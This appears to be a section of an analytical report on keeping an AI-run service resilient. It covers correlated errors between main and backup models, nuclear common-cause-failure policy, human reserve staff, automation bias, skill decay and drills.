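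The operator could compare the models only on decisions it can't undo. Knight and Leveson described a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement between them turned the signals red. The invented service could similarly hold a large payment whenever its two models disagreed and let small ones through.

A low correlation between errors does not prove that a weaker model has different blind spots. If the main model gets 3% of cases wrong, and a backup that gets 8% wrong repeats every one of those mistakes, the correlation is only 0.60. The operator should therefore measure what share of the main model's errors the backup repeats. The correlation also varies by task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, which are closer to refunds and claims than most benchmarks, and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.65.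 At 0.65, the strong backup in the table would repeat two-thirds of the main model's mistakes.

Other studies partly support choosing models whose errors differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of five forecasting models but the hardest to replace in a team, because its errors differed most from the others'. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compared only six arrangements on this question. When the second stage replaced the first stage's judge, the arrangement with the least similar errors gained 10 points and the one with the most similar errors gained three. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that mixing models improved accuracy by 12 to 17 points on one set of mathematics problems, but the gain almost disappeared on two harder sets where the models were about equally strong.

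There is also evidence against giving up accuracy to get more independent models. When Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used models to rank job applicants, the employers hired the best people with the newest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* itself found that a more independent group of models did not always produce the most accurate vote. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) shows that common measures of how much models differ partly reflect their accuracy. Even with a correction for accuracy, models with more shared errors gained less from voting, but the link was weak on hard questions, where a second opinion would be most useful.

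The data therefore support using a weaker but different model as a check, but give little reason to prefer it as the replacement. The weak backup gets 8% of cases wrong, so it would become the better choice if the main model's error rate rose above 8%, provided that whatever harmed the main model had not harmed the backup too.

Benchmarks measure the mistakes that models make on an ordinary day, so they can't show whether a backup model has the same fault as the main model when a service fails. If a provider releases a faulty update, another provider's model will probably be unaffected. In a service that handles 200,000 cases a day, if the update raised the main model's error rate from 3% to 5%, the two models would disagree on up to 4,000 more cases a day, and the operator could notice the change without reviewing every case. But a new kind of fraud that neither model recognises would raise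 both error rates and might leave the number of disagreements almost unchanged.

### Measuring the overlap

An operator can measure how many ordinary mistakes its own models share. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that testing cannot prove that separate programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare, as in aircraft controls. The invented service makes mistakes often enough to count. In a test of 10,000 past cases, a main model with a 3% error rate would get about 300 wrong. If the backup repeated 40% of those mistakes, the operator would know the true share to within about six percentage points. With 1,000 cases, there would be only about 30 mistakes and the margin would be about 18 points.

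When an operator tests a backup model, people have to work out the correct answers without seeing what the main AI decided. If the answers came from the main AI's past decisions, the backup would be marked right when it copied a mistake and wrong when it corrected one. The operator therefore needs some staff who can still do the work unaided, even if it plans to rely entirely on a second model.

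## Would a human reserve be independent of the AI it replaces?

The case for a human reserve rests on the claim that people share no failure mode with the AI. Staff who can do the work without AI still need electricity, a computer, the customer's records and a way to reach the customer, and the AI needs most of these too. How far the claim is true therefore depends on what has failed. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, the staff of an Anthropic customer would have kept their logins, files and telephones without any special preparation. If the invented service had kept its case files in Microsoft 365 that November, the outage would have stopped its staff as well as its AI.

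### What would the staff share with the AI?

| What staff need | How it could fail with the AI | What would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A power cut stops the office and any AI servers in it | A second site on another part of the grid, or staff at home in several areas |
| Network | Staff and AI use the same internet connection, or the same company to carry their traffic | A second connection from another company, over a different cable |
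| Login | The login service fails, or an attacker controls the accounts | Separate accounts on a separate login service |
| Case records | The database fails, or an attacker has altered it | A read-only copy elsewhere, with older versions kept |
| Telephones | An AI voice agent answers every call, or calls use the failed internet connection | A number that rings staff directly, on another company's lines |
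| Written procedures | The instructions exist only inside an AI assistant | Copies on paper and on each person's computer |
| Judgement | Staff have picked up the AI's mistakes, or ask another AI | Nothing the operator can install |

Even small risks add up across such a list. Suppose, with invented figures, that each time the AI fails, the power, network, logins, records, telephones and procedures each have a 3% chance of having failed too. If these failures are unrelated to one another, the staff will lack at least one of the six in 17% of cases (1 − 0.97⁶). In the beta-factor model, that is roughly a b of 17%, higher than the 10% assumed earlier for two AI providers. This comparison slightly overstates the staff's disadvantage, because a fault in the operator's records or login service would stop a backup model too. But an operator that has prepared nothing for its staff can't assume that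 they are more independent of the AI than a second provider would be.

The separate arrangements can also fail from the same cause. Staff who go home during a power cut may rely on mobile phones for their internet connection, and the San Francisco blackout seems to have disrupted the mobile network too.

Case records are the hardest to separate because they change all the time. If the invented service copied its records every hour, up to 8,300 new cases could be missing from the latest copy. Staff can't write their decisions into a read-only copy, so they need somewhere else to record them until the operator can merge them with the main database. If an attacker has been altering the records for three weeks, a recent copy is no help because it will contain the same changes. The operator would need a version from before the break-in and a way to reconstruct what has happened since.

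The people who repair the service may depend on the AI too. In Virtualization Review's *Cloud Resilience Expert*, IT analyst Greg Schulz warns that a company that cuts its IT staff because AI can help the rest has made the AI a single point of failure. The article recommends that repair instructions, contact lists and configuration details should not exist only inside an AI service. Otherwise, when the AI failed, an IT team that had to open the separate records for the reserve would lose its instructions too. Schulz was speaking at an event sponsored by Veeam, which sells backup software, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

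### Manual controls in nuclear power stations

Engineers and regulators have worried about common-cause failures in nuclear reactors since the 1960s. A reactor has a protection system that shuts it down or starts emergency cooling when something goes wrong, and the plant has several copies of it in case one breaks. When the copies are digital and run the same software, a single design error can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy on such failures in 1993 and revised it in 2023.

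*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out a policy with four points. A company that wants to install a digital system must assess whether the plant has enough other defences. It must analyse each common-cause failure that could plausibly occur. For each one, it must show that it can prevent the failure or limit the effects, or that the failure adds little risk. If it can't, it must provide a different means of doing the job. Finally, the main control room must have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. Operators must be able to use them to start the critical safety functions and watch the readings they need.

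*Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a request to the commissioners, gives the reasons for the revision. The NRC's staff thought the 1993 policy had worked, but it required a different backup whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, even if a risk assessment showed that the backup would add little. The staff thought digital design and risk assessment methods had matured enough to allow more flexibility.

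The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked for the same flexibility for manual controls, but the staff objected that without independent displays and controls, operators could not run the critical functions by hand if the digital system failed. The commissioners partly accepted the industry's position. Their text limits the requirement to "risk-informed critical safety functions" and lets a company propose a different approach if the plant would be equally safe. They also left in force a 1993 ruling that the manual controls need not be hardwired.

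The NRC's rules may change further. NRC (2025) proposed adopting a newer edition of the industry standard for safety systems, and the agency has since proposed its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades.

Dorman names five functions that the manual controls cover: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant, isolating the containment building, and keeping that building intact. Nobody expects the operators to keep generating electricity by hand. A guaranteed minimum for the invented service would follow the same principle if it covered blocked payments for rent and medicine and left address changes until later.

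The precedent is less helpful on volume, because one command in a control room can start a whole safety system, while each of the invented service's 10,000 urgent cases a day needs its own decision. The policy also doesn't prefer people in general. NRC accepts either an automatic or a manual backup to replace a disabled safety function, provided that it acts in time.

Nobody can estimate b, but NRC has a practical way to work without it. Dorman wrote that experience was too limited to put a reliable probability on common-cause failures in digital systems. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review applications, therefore lets a company calculate the risk as if the failure were certain to happen. The invented service's operator could likewise assume that the AI and the login service had failed together, and work out what its staff could still do, instead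 of estimating how often this would happen.

To keep a backup independent, the guidance also advises that separate systems should not share power supplies, communications equipment or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both. Manual controls should connect downstream of anything that the failure they are meant to cover could disable. In the invented service, a staff member who releases a payment should therefore send the instruction straight to the payment system, because an instruction sent through the software that coordinates the AI's work could get stuck there.

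A common-cause failure can also make a system act when it shouldn't. If a faulty AI kept closing accounts while the reserve staff tried to reopen them, the staff would need a way to lock the AI out of the account system. NRC reviewers check that safety commands take priority when systems share equipment, and the operator could similarly give a person's decision priority over the AI's.

Reviewers want more evidence for standby equipment than for equipment in continuous use. A separate emergency login that nobody has tried for a year may have expired, so the operator would do better to have some staff use it every day.

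### Is there enough time?

The NRC relies on a manual action only if the company has shown that operators can complete it in time (NRC, 2016). The time available depends on how the plant would behave after the failure. To find the time required, the company lists every step, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and estimates how long each takes. It must include the time needed to diagnose the fault, travel and call in anyone who is not on shift, and it can rely only on equipment that would still work.

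The time available must exceed the time required by a margin that allows for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time staff would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. The NRC examines the plan more closely if the margin is under half an hour.

For urgent cases, the invented service has 48 hours, the limit suggested earlier. The table adds up invented times for two kinds of failure.

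| Step | Outage at the AI provider | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and confirm the failure | 0.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Decide to call in the reserve | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Assemble the staff | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Log in and open usable records | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Time required before work starts | 14 hours | 42 hours |
| Margin within 48 hours | 34 hours | 6 hours |

Suppose the worst single mistake is sending the call to an old list of phone numbers, which causes an eight-hour delay because the operator has to wait for the next shift. The plan passes the test for an outage but fails it for a break-in, where the margin is only six hours. The operator could fix this without hiring anyone by having the IT team prepare clean records while the reserve assembles. Work could then start after 30 hours, leaving a margin of 18 hours.

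A reserve that starts on time can still leave urgent cases waiting too long if its staff work too slowly. The smaller reserve clears urgent cases only as fast as they arrive, so if it takes 14 hours to start, each case waits about 14 hours. If cases took twice as long as planned, the queue would keep growing, and every urgent case that arrived more than 34 hours after the failure would wait longer than two days.

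In a silent failure, the time to act may run out before anyone calls the reserve. If the AI wrongly blocks a customer's payment, the customer starts waiting immediately, even if the operator doesn't discover the mistake for three days. The NRC advises companies to consider automation when people can't act in time. For the invented service, a rule might automatically send any blocked rent payment to a person within a day, whether or not the AI seems to be working.

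The estimates also need testing by people other than those who made them. NRC expects every crew to carry out the action in a realistic simulator. The crews' average time must be no longer than the estimate, and the slowest crew must finish with the full margin to spare. To meet this standard, an operator of an AI-run service would need to test its night and weekend teams, with the AI and all its tools switched off, rather than test only its best team once on a weekday afternoon. NRC doesn't expect companies to repeat the full test periodically, but they must keep checking that staff can still perform the action.

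### Deference to wrong advice

A reserve that passes all these tests could still repeat the AI's mistakes. When the AI stops partway through a case, the file may already contain its summary, risk score and recommendation. These are probably sound after an ordinary outage, but after a silent failure or a break-in they may be wrong, and the staff may follow them anyway.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how strongly wrong advice affects experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

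| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the results may not carry over exactly to a real product. An AI that was wrong 3% of the time, like the one in the hypothetical service, would give its users fewer chances to become suspicious, so they might trust it even more.

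Training in AI doesn't seem to reliably stop people from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who all had such training. Those given advice containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The effect was much smaller than among the radiologists, but the doctors' scores covered all their cases, while the radiologists' figures covered only the cases with wrong suggestions.

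To remove some of this influence, the operator should separate facts, such as which documents have arrived, from the AI's opinions in the handover record described earlier. After a silent failure or a break-in, the operator could then check the facts and show them to the staff without the AI's risk scores and recommendations.

### Mistakes that remain after the AI has gone

Hiding the AI's advice from reserve staff keeps their judgment independent only if they have not already learned from it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with or without help from a biased AI. When those who had used the AI later did the task alone, they made the same errors as the AI.

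This finding matters for a human reserve because many of its members would have worked alongside the AI before it failed. The task was artificial, though, and staff who had years of practice before the AI arrived might be harder to influence. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a similar task in which people sorted tissue samples, first with a biased AI and then without it. It found that a warning about AI errors reduced the effect. The operator could easily include such a warning in its training, but would still have to check whether it worked.

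The evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found the correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, also tested whether those errors had spread to human forecasts. It used Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the study compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

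The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But those answers often lay in the same direction as the truth, so people would have moved that way anyway as news came in. After allowing for this, the study estimated that the crowd moved only 0.23 percentage points towards the models' answer for every ten points between that answer and its old forecast. The plausible range was −0.27 to 0.73 points, so the true effect could be zero.

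The small effect the study estimated could also be real, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size and would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. Two months after ChatGPT's launch was also early to look for an influence, and nobody could have copied the three models in the study because none of them existed then. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three. The result is therefore weak evidence that staff who use an AI every day would stay independent of it.

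Another possibility, according to the study, is that people and models make similar mistakes because the models learned from what people wrote. Before ChatGPT, the crowd was already too high or too low on much the same subjects as the models (a correlation of 0.87). The comparison covered only five subject areas, so the match could be a coincidence, and it disappeared in the 60 later questions. But if the explanation is right, even staff who have never used an AI would share some of its mistakes.

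### Staff who use AI without saying so

Members of the reserve might also use an AI that the operator doesn't know about. Someone with a long queue could photograph a claim letter on their phone and ask a chatbot what to decide. The operator might then be paying for human judgement but getting the judgement of a second model, perhaps from the same provider as the main one.

This would distort the operator's planning even before a failure. Suppose a quarter of the 308 people on shift needed 12 minutes per case with a chatbot but 18 without it. In tests, the team would clear 10,000 cases a day. If the main provider's outage also stopped the chatbot, the team would clear about 9,200. That loss is modest, but in a silent failure the same people might repeat the main model's mistakes while the operator believed a person had checked those cases independently.

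Hidden use would also spoil the tests of backup models described earlier, which need correct answers that people have worked out unaided.

Even with a ban on chatbots, the operator would not know whether staff were using them. Blocking chatbots on work computers doesn't block them on personal phones, and the operator can't take phones away from staff who work at home. It could run some drills in a supervised room and compare the results with those from ordinary shifts. If the same people were much slower under supervision, or stopped making mistakes typical of a particular model, the operator would have reason to suspect hidden chatbot use, although nerves could also slow people down.

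### What can the operator build, and what must it measure?

The operator can give the human reserve its own power, networks, logins, records, telephones and procedures, and can test their independence by switching off the shared versions and seeing whether staff can still work. Judgement needs a different test, because separate equipment cannot stop staff from learning the AI's habits.

One such test would use 300 past cases that the main AI got wrong, mixed with 300 that it got right so that the staff can't guess which is which. The correct answers should come from later events, such as successful appeals and confirmed frauds, because staff who had absorbed the AI's mistakes might also mark them as correct. At 12 minutes each, the 600 cases would take 120 hours. The operator should give the same cases to people who know the work but have never used the AI. Both groups will repeat some of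 the AI's mistakes because some cases are hard for everyone, so the difference between the groups shows how much the staff have picked up from working with the AI. With 300 of the AI's mistakes, a gap of ten percentage points would probably be too large to be chance.

Even if the gap were large, the reserve's members could still decide urgent cases during an outage. But the operator could not rely on them to notice a silent failure or to correct the bad decisions it had caused. For that, the operator would need people who had learned the job without the AI, and would have to keep some of them from seeing the AI's answers.

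## How quickly do unused skills fade, and what keeps them usable?

When an AI first takes over a service, most of the staff already know how to do the work without it. A human reserve can lose that ability because those people forget the job through lack of use, or because people who join later never learn it. Newcomers who never learned the job need full training rather than the refresher that would probably be enough for former practitioners, and more of the reserve may be in that position as experienced staff leave. If 15% of the invented service's reserve left and were replaced each year, people who had joined since the AI arrived would make up 56% of it after five years and 80% after ten.

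### How fast does a learned skill fade?

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and took a test later. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person does only as well as someone who ranked 84th out of 100 straight after training. The paper's summary reports almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice.

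In the detailed results, the loss did not grow steadily with time. It was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.27 (not 1.4) after more than a year, though the last figure is based on only three results. The studies at each interval tested different people on different tasks, so the figures don't show how one group's skills fade over time, and 88% of the results came from laboratories.

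Losses seem to be smaller after training at work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports an average loss of 0.38 across 111 results. For breaks longer than a day, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 but had no clear relation to the length of the break.

A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), did find a steady decline. It combined 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimated that people's accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months. But the analysis covered only skills with a physical component, and judging an insurance claim is almost entirely mental. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75),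 so the staff of the invented service might forget faster.

Reserve members might also forget more slowly than the people in these studies, most of whom had only just learned the task, because some of the reserve would have years of experience. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 analysis, found that real-world skills faded more slowly than laboratory ones and that people who had occasional chances to use a skill kept more of it. People also perform poorly on their first attempts after a break but improve quickly (Tatel, 2023), so a reserve would be weakest on the first day of a failure.

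To convert these losses roughly into daily output, suppose the invented service's average of 12 minutes per case has a standard deviation of three minutes, and that the whole loss appears as slower work. After a loss of 0.38 standard deviations, reserve staff would take about 13 minutes per case, and the 308 people on shift would clear about 9,100 cases a day instead of 10,000. After a loss of 1.15, they would take over 15 minutes and clear about 7,800. The reserve would still work after either loss, but without spare capacity it would fall behind on urgent cases from the start.

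### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are in a similar position to staff who work alongside an AI, because they fly often but automation does most of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, and all had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls. Only two still sometimes practised without either.

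The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While approaching the airport area without either aid, they left the assigned course on one of 48 occasions and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots seven times. With the autopilot on, they missed the speed by that much four times.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight. Navigating without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one made no significant navigation errors. Nearly all of them could still operate the older radio equipment. Their errors came from failing to keep checking where they were and what had to happen next.

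Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. Its results are consistent with a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but became much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

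Handling a case is more like navigating an aircraft than holding it steady. A former claims handler would probably remember how to open a file and issue a refund, but might forget to check which deadline applied or whether the customer had already appealed.

Staff who approve hundreds of correct AI decisions a day may get very little practice at making those decisions themselves. Supervising the AI closely might help preserve their skills. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea, but inattentive pilots might navigate worse whatever their habits with automation. Casner and colleagues also doubt that people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

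### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its automation had switched to a simpler mode, which immediately made the pilots' task harder.

Airbus calls the aircraft's control modes "laws". The computers move down through them as more equipment fails.

| Control mode | What the computers do | What the pilots have to do |
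|---|---|---|
| Normal law | Turn stick movements into smooth manoeuvres and refuse any that would stall the aircraft | Decide where the aircraft should go |
| Alternate law | Still interpret the stick, but without most of the protective limits | Also keep the aircraft from stalling |
| Direct law | Pass stick movements straight to the control surfaces | Also judge the effect of each movement and keep the aircraft balanced |
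| Mechanical backup | Nothing | Hold the aircraft roughly steady with the rudder pedals and a trim wheel while they try to restore the computers |

Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on flight 447. The readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the controls changed from normal law, in which the computers are designed to prevent a stall, to alternate law. The aircraft could still fly, and the readings recovered within about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

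French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. To that extent, they had never learned the skill, rather than losing it. Training might not have been enough, because the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and sounded again when the nose came down. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it seemed to bring the warning back.

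Casner and colleagues included a similar failure in their simulator tests by making every airspeed reading wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 identified it, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

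Reserve staff at the invented service could face a similar surprise. In the earlier example of a backup that finishes 85% of cases, the 30,000 left for people each day would probably be the hardest ones. At 24 minutes each, the 308 people on shift could clear only 5,000 of them. Staff who had practised on ordinary cases would also have seen few hard ones. The backup might also lack the main AI's check against paying the same claim twice, without anyone having told the staff.

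Drills should therefore cover both when the backup is running and people handle the work it leaves undone, and when everything is off. The operator should also give staff a short list of the checks that are missing in each case.

### What happened when doctors worked without their AI?

Some doctors use AI during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. If they come to rely on the markings, they might find fewer adenomas without them.

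*Augmentation or erosion* found only one study that tested this directly, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in four Polish centres. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

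Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients doctors examined without AI in the later months may have differed from those they examined earlier, and three months on each side is too short to rule out an existing trend or a seasonal effect. The study also covered only one country.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

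| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change from the first period to the last in either group. They also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) in which doctors maintained their unaided detection rates over three years, though improvement from experience over that time could hide a loss of skill.

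The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The two studies also used different measures, and a polyp of 5 mm is not always an adenoma.

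Timing may explain the rest of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients during the months when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

If that is right, the Polish study is the better guide to an outage, when people have to work without an AI they used the day before. The Norwegian trial is closer to a withdrawal that gives staff weeks to readjust. An operator could plan for lower accuracy in the first days of any failure and have a second person check irreversible decisions. The doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies throughout, so neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing the work altogether.

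### Staff who never learned the job

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. They randomly divided 52 software developers into two equal groups. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used. One group could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

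The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not clearly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of those who worked without AI. A manager who saw only the finished work would have thought the AI group was more capable.

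How people used the assistant may matter as much as whether they had one. Four developers who let it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI, which Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives as 67%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so those who scored higher may already have been better learners.

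The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. In an earlier study, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with a code generator did about as well without it as beginners who had never had one. A week later they did slightly better, though that difference could be chance. They had also modified code by hand after each training task in which they could use the generator. That practice may have protected their skills, and an operator could easily copy it.

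The danger for the invented service is that its reserve may have enough members but too few who can work without AI. A new employee might close thousands of cases with the AI's help, receive good reviews and still be unable to decide one alone. The operator could have each new member of the reserve work without AI for the first three months, or about 2,100 cases. It could then let them use the AI and test them without it before counting them toward the minimum human capacity.

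### Drills, simulators and real cases

The operator can keep people in practice with occasional drills, a simulator, scheduled days without AI, or a permanent share of live cases to handle. The schedules in the table are examples, and the case counts assume 12 minutes per case and 6.5 productive hours a day.

| Practice | Example for each person | Unaided cases a year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
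| Drill | Two days a year with the AI off | 65 | The months between drills |
| Simulator | Half a day a month on past cases | 195 | Real customers and consequences |
| Scheduled work without AI | One day a month | 390 | Most rare kinds of case |
| Permanent share of live cases | One day a week | About 1,500 | Some rare kinds of case |

Nobody seems to have compared all four in one service, so the evidence for each is indirect. Drills twice a year are probably too rare to maintain skill. If accuracy in casework fades as it does in physical tasks, then between one drill and the next people would lose nearly half of what they had learned. Drills are more useful for finding practical problems, such as expired logins and outdated telephone lists.

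A simulator can present cases that staff may not see on an ordinary day. The operator could load 50 examples of a rare fraud, include a backup model that makes mistakes, and mark the answers immediately because it already knows the outcomes. It should vary the failures so that staff don't learn only the familiar ones. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain the thinking skills that the pilots in their study lacked.

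The simulator should look like the real system. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost an average of 2.07 standard deviations of skill when the test conditions differed from their training, compared with 0.94 when the conditions were similar. Only four results came from different conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, someone who has practised on tidy summaries in a classroom may struggle with a scanned letter and three conflicting customer records.

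Staff should also usually practise whole cases. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, reviewed experiments from the 1960s that compared practising a whole task with practising parts of it. Whole-task practice worked best for a reaction-time task and a tracking task, but practising parts worked best for a procedure with several steps. Some practice was better than none in all three experiments. In the invented service, a new member might first rehearse the difficult steps, such as checking a claimant's identity by phone, then move on to whole cases.

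Giving staff a permanent share of live cases also keeps their logins and equipment in daily use. The staff answer these cases without AI help, and the operator needs those answers to test backup models. However, some customers get slower service as a result.

The skills staff keep also depend on which cases they handle. They stop practising ordinary cases if they receive only the ones the AI finds difficult, and they aren't ready for a crisis if they receive only easy ones. A random sample would avoid both problems but would contain few urgent cases. If one case in twenty is urgent, the operator could have people handle all the urgent ones all the time. An AI failure would then change little for customers with urgent cases. But if the AI were faster and more accurate than people, those customers would get worse service whenever it was working.

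This practice works only if staff do it without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. The participants were paid strangers with little reason to care about learning, so employees might cheat less often.

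### One day a week for 2,475 people

The reserve can do more in a failure if more people share the live cases. The 5% minimum takes 495 full-time posts, or 2,475 working days a week. The operator could instead split those days among 2,475 people, who would each handle live cases one day a week and do other work for the operator on the other four. The service would handle the same number of cases by hand in an ordinary week, but if the operator called in all 2,475 people full time, they could cover about 25% of normal volume.

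| Days each person spends on unaided cases | People in the rotation | Unaided cases per person a year | Share of volume if all work full time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five a week | 495 | 7,400 | 5% |
| Five a fortnight | 990 | 3,700 | 10% |
| One a week | 2,475 | 1,500 | 25% |
| One a fortnight | 4,950 | 740 | 50% |

The rotation would make the reserve much more useful in a long failure. If 1% of waiting cases became urgent each day, as in the earlier example, the full-time team would fall behind on the second day. A rotation that could clear 50,000 cases a day would keep up with urgent cases for nearly four weeks.

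People who do the work one day a week would probably be slower than full-time specialists. If they took 15 minutes per case instead of 12, the rotation would cover 4% of volume in an ordinary week and 20% in a failure. The operator would need about 620 posts' worth of time, instead of 495, to get back to 5% in an ordinary week. Even so, the rotation would handle far more cases in an emergency than the 495 specialists would. Its members would have to take an hour per case for the two to be equal.

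The larger problem may be that the 2,475 people's usual work stops when the operator calls them in. If they normally answer complaints or investigate fraud, that work may stop just as a faulty AI has produced more of both than usual. The operator would also need desks, logins and equipment for about 1,540 people on shift a day, instead of 308. It could choose people whose usual work can wait two weeks, such as those who write training material or plan new products, but few companies have 2,475 of them. A smaller company could rotate 990 people and still double its emergency capacity.

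A rotation of one day a week lets each person use the skill long before the decline in the 2025 analysis would become large, but new members would take five times as long to gain the same experience as they would full time. The operator could have them work on unaided cases full time for their first three months and then join the weekly rotation.

### Could the service run for 72 hours without AI?

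A proposal written with chemical plants in mind would require an operator to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. The operator would decide beforehand which signs should lead staff to switch the AI off and who may give the order. It would measure how long people took to bring the work under control, how many mistakes they made and what share of staff had taken part in such drills. When the AI came back, it would at first only give advice, and people would keep making the decisions and compare them with its suggestions.

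The proposal's main example is imaginary, and nobody seems to have published results from a plant or service that ran the test. The three-day length is also arbitrary. A service could pass and still fail during a longer withdrawal, such as the 19-day suspension of Fable 5.

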